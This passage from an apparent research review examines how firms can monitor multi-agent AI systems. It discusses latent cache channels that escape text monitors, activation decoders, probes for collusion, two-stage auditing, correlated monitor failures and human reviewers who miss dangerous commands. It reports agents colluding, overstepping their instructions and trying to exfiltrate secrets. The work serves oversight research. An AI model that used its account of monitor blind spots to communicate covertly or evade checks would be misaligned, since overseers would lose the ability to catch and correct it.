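The most direct remedy is to require text wherever one agent hands work to another. *Beyond tokens* (2026) distinguishes numbers that stay inside one model from numbers that pass between agents, and only the second kind needs a shared format and access controls. A firm can enforce a text-only rule at that boundary without restricting how each model reasons internally. The receiver then reads text, so its training against injections applies again. However, the rule removes most of the speed advantage that made caches attractive.

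Sending text alongside the cache is a weaker compromise. Agents in *HyLaT* (2026) send both, and an analysis of their attention suggests that both influence their decisions. A monitor that approves the text has therefore checked only part of the message. Requiring agents to send only text makes auditing easier but not complete, because ordinary text may also contain signals that human readers do not notice.

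Other researchers have worked on protecting the cache. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark that reveals whether anyone has altered the cache in transit, and *Vision Wormhole* (2026) describes a way to tie each cache to its sender and session. Like signatures on text messages, neither helps against a compromised sender. *LCGuard* (2026) transforms a cache so that the receiver can recover less of the sender's private data, but a monitor still can't read the message.

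A monitor could instead try to translate the numbers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need questions. One model turns an activation h into a short description z, a second turns z back into numbers h′, and training brings h′ close to h. If z leaves out something important, the second model should have trouble rebuilding h.

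Such decoders are not fully reliable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the autoencoders' descriptions were readable and informative for three Anthropic models, but they also made false claims about the text the model had read, and further training did not make these claims rarer. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts when researchers train them further on activations related to those concepts. An auditor could use a decoder's output as a lead, but can't rely on it to approve payments, because the decoder might invent an account number. These tools also read activations rather than caches, so a firm would need access to the sending model or a decoder adapted to caches.

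Detecting a particular kind of misconduct may be easier than translating everything. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, had agents bid in simulated auctions and monitored their hidden states for collusion. The AUROC was 0.993 when the agents used the same model and 0.854 when they used different ones. Those averages combine collusion through text and through hidden states, so they do not measure how well the monitor caught collusion through hidden states alone.

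*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, November 2026) proposes building monitoring into the model. It responds to GPT-6 Astra, which can do difficult tasks with little written reasoning for a monitor to read. Many large models already contain experts, small sub-networks among which a router chooses for each token. Watts and Sokol would train certain experts and larger modules to hold dangerous capabilities, such as virology or hacking, and others to hold skills such as long-term planning and deception. A monitor would record the router's choices. Heavy use of virology and deception together, for example, could stop the run or trigger a closer review.

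Watts and Sokol have not tested the design. They cite earlier work that confined knowledge to chosen parts of small models, in one case with a penalty of about 6%, and propose five experiments. The most revealing would penalise a model for using a labelled expert and check whether the expert's skill disappears or moves elsewhere. If it moves, the router's choices will no longer be a reliable signal. They also acknowledge that a model might assemble a dangerous capability from harmless ones, and that developers would probably have to adopt the design before training begins.

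Even if the design worked, it would show which capabilities a model used but not what it told another agent. Paying a forger takes the same skills as paying a supplier, so the router's choices would probably look the same. The design suits rare, specialised dangers much better than fraud in everyday work.

### Planted markers and known messages

Firms could measure how complete their records are by planting harmless markers, each designed to cause a small, recognisable action. Testers would put one in shared memory, one in an instruction file, one in a changed tool description and one in a request that passes through several agents. They would then count how many markers and how many of the resulting actions appear in the agents' traces and in the operating system's record. People who know where the monitors are should choose some of the locations. Induced hardware faults need a separate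 test, because they can corrupt the records as well as the run.

For latent channels, Cheng and colleagues' method already supplies messages with known private contents. Researchers could give a receiver and a decoder the same cache and ask both for the account number in it. Some caches should come from attackers who know how the decoder works and try to mislead it. If the decoder recovered what the receiver acted on and invented nothing, these channels would be about as easy to audit as text. A monitor could not have checked any fact that the receiver used but the decoder missed.

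The same experiment should measure how much of the speed gain remains if agents reason in numbers but exchange text at every boundary. Developers have little reason to give up readable messages if most of the gain remains, but commercial pressure will favour caches if most of it disappears. Buyers still have some influence, because translated caches are only beginning to appear as a hosted service and a contract can require agents to exchange text.

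## What checks cost and whether they fail together

A contract that requires agents to exchange readable text leaves the firm with a lot of text to check. Scoring each message takes time, costs money and may set off a false alarm. A second or third monitor adds more delay, expense and false alarms, so it is worth having only if it catches attacks that the others miss.

### One attack in 10,000 runs

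Suppose a run contains 50 messages and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, it flags about 39% of harmless runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Suppose also that one run in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor catches 90% of attacks. In 100,000 runs, it catches nine of the ten attacks and flags more than 39,000 harmless runs, so only about one flagged run in 4,400 is an attack.

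The share of flagged runs that are attacks is the monitor's precision:

precision = πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of runs that are attacks, d the share of attacks caught and f the share of harmless runs flagged. With π and d as above, lowering the false positive rate or judging each run only once has these effects:

| False positive rate | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged runs per attack caught |
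|---|---|---|
| 1% per message | 39% | 4,400 |
| 0.1% per message | 4.9% | 540 |
| 0.01% per message | 0.5% | 56 |
| 1% per run | 1% | 110 |
| 0.1% per run | 0.1% | 12 |

A single judgement at the end of a run comes too late to stop a payment. A stricter threshold also misses more attacks, an effect the table does not include. Raghav (2026) measured this in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, using simulated workplaces where one agent pressed another to reveal a secret. A probe on the second agent's activations, set to flag 5% of harmless calls, caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. Runs in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 calls, so the probe would have flagged about 69% of those runs if its errors were independent. It flagged 59%, because the flags clustered in the same runs. When Raghav raised the threshold until only about one such run in 20 was flagged,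 the probe caught 26% of the runs that leaked.

Attacks are far more common in most published tests than in real traffic, so the tests understate the share of a detector's alarms that would be false in use. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in the 11 evaluations they examined. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879, but it raised 12 false alarms for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks, and about 250 when 0.1% were. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a prompt-injection detector whose precision fell from 89% to 7% when attacks fell from 10% of inputs to 0.1%.

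New tools can also raise the false positive rate. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested, which used the sequence of tool calls, flagged 4.5% of harmless runs when all the tools had appeared in its training data and 74% when none had. Hiding some tool names during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%.

A firm can also improve precision by checking only where an attack would do serious harm, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, one in 50 includes a payment, and every attack targets a payment, then one payment run in 200 is an attack. If a check on those runs had a 1% false positive rate per run, nearly one in three of the runs it flagged would be attacks.

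### Cheap rules before an expensive model

In the cost formula that Pramod and colleagues use, every token a monitor reads or writes adds to the cost, so rereading a run makes monitoring more expensive. A monitor that reads each of 50 equally long messages once reads 50 messages. If it rereads the whole run after every message, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275, about 25 times as much. The cost may rise by less than that, because providers often charge less for text their model has already processed.

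Two-stage auditing reduces this cost by using simple rules to choose which actions a model examines. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, October 2026) describes one version. Its rules match either a single action, such as a shell command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the agent's recent history and decides whether to block the action.

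The method was tested on two simulated systems, with ten attack runs and ten harmless runs on each. In one, an outside agent tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to get a database destroyed. The method flagged all 20 attack runs and no harmless ones, using 82% fewer tokens than auditing every action in one system and 86% fewer in the other. With only 20 attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. The attackers did not adapt to the monitor. Most of the token saving arose because the harmless runs contained little that would trigger the rules.

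A larger test on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe, was less favourable. Auditing every action caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs, while the two-stage method caught 72.8% with 69% fewer tokens. False positives fell from 11.8% to 5.9%. However, the method's 59 detections include 14 that Zhang and colleagues counted because the model's provider refused to process the audit request. The rules also let some harmful actions through unexamined, including browser clicks recorded without the text of the button.

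Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage monitor in commercial use that replaces most requests for the user's approval. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and the second reasons more slowly about anything the first flags. On 10,000 real actions by employees, the second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. It can only clear flags, so it cannot catch anything the first stage missed.

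If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions and its errors are independent, a run with 50 checked actions has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. Anthropic reduces the harm by letting the agent try another approach after a block. The software stops the agent and turns to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, so a wrong block usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task.

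### Delays and lost work

*AgentBouncer* (November 2026) compares defences for coding agents on 85 programming tasks and 340 fixed attacks. The paper's own defence checks what a program asks the operating system to do, such as opening a file. One task produced about 28,000 of these requests, and asking a model about each would have taken about 25 hours and cost about $13. A list of trusted resources and a store of earlier decisions settled all but about eight of the requests.

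| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| Fixed rules (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| A model that judges each call (Llama Guard) | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| A model that reviews events afterwards (AgentSentinel) | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 3.4% |

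AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and the model cost by 38%. AgentSentinel, which called a model about 64 times per task, more than quadrupled both. AgentBouncer's false alarms did little harm because it refused a single request and let the rest of the tool call continue, so only 0.25% of harmless calls failed.

Checks that use only rules can take almost no time. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a monitor that took 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's model. But in one test it did only slightly better than stopping the same number of runs at random. Checks may also cause wrong answers, as when MESA's detector lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by monitoring every channel.

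Some monitors raise few alarms even at very large scale. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over five months and tens of millions of runs, and that deliberate tests caused many of those alerts. The monitor reviewed runs afterwards. The alert count doesn't measure how much misconduct the monitor missed.

### Three monitors, one blind spot

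Three checks that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if their errors are unrelated. If they fail on the same inputs, they still miss 10%. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a model from reliability engineering for the cases in between. If a share γ of attacks defeats every check for a common reason, and each check independently misses a share q of the rest, then the share that gets past all k checks is

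γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ

Suppose half of each check's misses have a common cause. Then γ is 5%, q is about 5.3%, and three checks together miss slightly over 5%. Adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring that below 5%.

Adding checks also adds false alarms if any one check can block an action. Three independent checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, would wrongly block about 3% of harmless actions. Requiring all three to agree before blocking an action nearly eliminates false alarms, but then they catch only 73% of attacks.

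Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. With an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, the panel was worth

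9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

and it did no better than its best member. The task was not attack detection, so the figure for security monitors may differ. Ghanem and Al-Bander also show that correlations between pairs don't reveal how many attacks would defeat every check. Two models that fit the same pairwise figures predict that nine checks would miss 4.6% or 0.9%.

A person may not be an independent check either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers caught six of the 116 that the monitor missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the monitor's. Adding their review to the monitor would have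 cut the share missed only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The testers also became less attentive, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so developers with more at stake might do better.

Giving checks different inputs can make them somewhat more independent. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tools' results, so the text of a forged email cannot reach it directly. A separate probe screens the results. Without those results, however, the monitor cannot determine whether the account in a payment call came from the supplier file or the forged email. By contrast, when Raghav paired a probe with a text check on the same input and required both to agree, the best pair caught nine of 38 leaking runs, one fewer than the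 probe alone. TriShieldRAG's checks also failed together when one attacker had written most of the passages they judged.

### Grading an audit of the invoices

Ghanem and Al-Bander turn these concerns into an audit protocol that grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system's own operators | Another team in the same firm | A separate firm that the operator pays | A body that a third party appoints and pays |
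| Shared components | Same model, tools and hosting | Another model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Another company's model and tools | No shared AI model, and a separate route to the data |
| Records | The agent's own account | The provider's logs | Signed records with an outside witness | Records from software whose identity the hardware certifies |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a supplier doesn't disclose which model and tools it uses, the grade for shared components can be at most 1.

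The office assistant's own monthly report on its payments would get 0 for control, components and records. If the firm's internal auditors instead rechecked the invoices with a second agent that used the same model and the provider's logs, they would get 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for records, so the overall grade would still be 0. Small print that fools the assistant may well fool the second agent too. An outside firm could match invoices to orders with another company's model and a fixed program, using certified records. It would get 2, 3 and 3, for an overall grade of 2. The fixed program needs its own connection to the supplier file, because a faulty connection shared with the assistant would cause errors in both.

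Under the protocol's mathematical model, the internal audit reports only 5.9% of the missed invoice errors it could in principle detect, while the outside audit reports at least 77% of every kind of fault considered. Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the model's inputs instead of measuring them, and plausible changes to those inputs move the 5.9% figure between 2% and 16%. The overall grade can also mislead. In the same model, an internal team that scores 3 for components and for records, but only 1 overall, reports at least 51% of every kind of fault, while an audit that scores 2 in every respect, and so 2 overall, reports only about 46% of some kinds.

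### Components from different suppliers

When several companies supply the parts, none of them can run every check:

| Party | Can usually check | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The firm that runs the assistant | Messages, tool calls, supplier file, its own computers' records | Activations of rented models, other companies' internal logs |
| The model's provider | Text sent to the model, activations | Supplier file, messages that bypass the model |
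| The supplier of an outside agent | That agent's instructions, reasoning and tool calls | The firm's orders and the rest of the run |
| The payment service | The payment requests it receives | The email or instruction behind them |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the contracts allow | Everything else |

The firm is best placed to combine the evidence, but it may lack evidence about what an outside agent did. Anthropic checks work when the main agent hands it to a subagent and again when the subagent returns it, and the second check reads the subagent's full history of actions. With another company's agent, the firm could run the first check, but the second could read only the returned message unless the contract provided the logs.

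Lack of access to activations may matter less, since a simple classifier trained on text reached an AUROC of 0.96 in Raghav's test, compared with 0.98 for the probe, though the classifier needed labelled examples of leaks. The law fills few of the gaps in access. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not require the logs to reveal tampering, and an invoice assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

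### When a monitor pays for itself

Monitoring saves money when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of computing and of reviewing false alarms. With L for the loss from one attack, c for computing per run and r for reviewing one alarm, the condition is approximately

πdL > c + fr

If one run in 10,000 is an attack that would cost €50,000, and the monitor stops 90% of attacks, it prevents an average loss of €4.50 per run. At €5 per review, the 39% false alarm rate costs about €2 per run, which leaves about €2.50 for computing and delay. If an attack would cost only €500, the benefit falls to 4.5 cents per run and the monitor costs far more than it saves. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack the monitor flags. If they recognised only 13.6%, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the €4.50 benefit would fall to about 61 cents, less than the cost of the reviews.

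To find out whether monitoring every channel is practical, researchers would need to test it in one working system. They could estimate false alarms from several months of ordinary traffic, and detection from attacks planted by people who know the simple rules. They should run the system with only a gate on the payment call, then add two-stage auditing, and then add a monitor on every message. For each attack, they should record which checks missed it, whether a reviewer recognised it, the delay, and the legitimate work lost.

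Monitoring every channel would pay for itself if the additional monitors stopped enough attacks that the payment gate missed. If they mostly caught attacks the gate would have stopped, the firm would do better to spend the money on accurate supplier records and on a check that shares neither a model nor a data source with the assistant.
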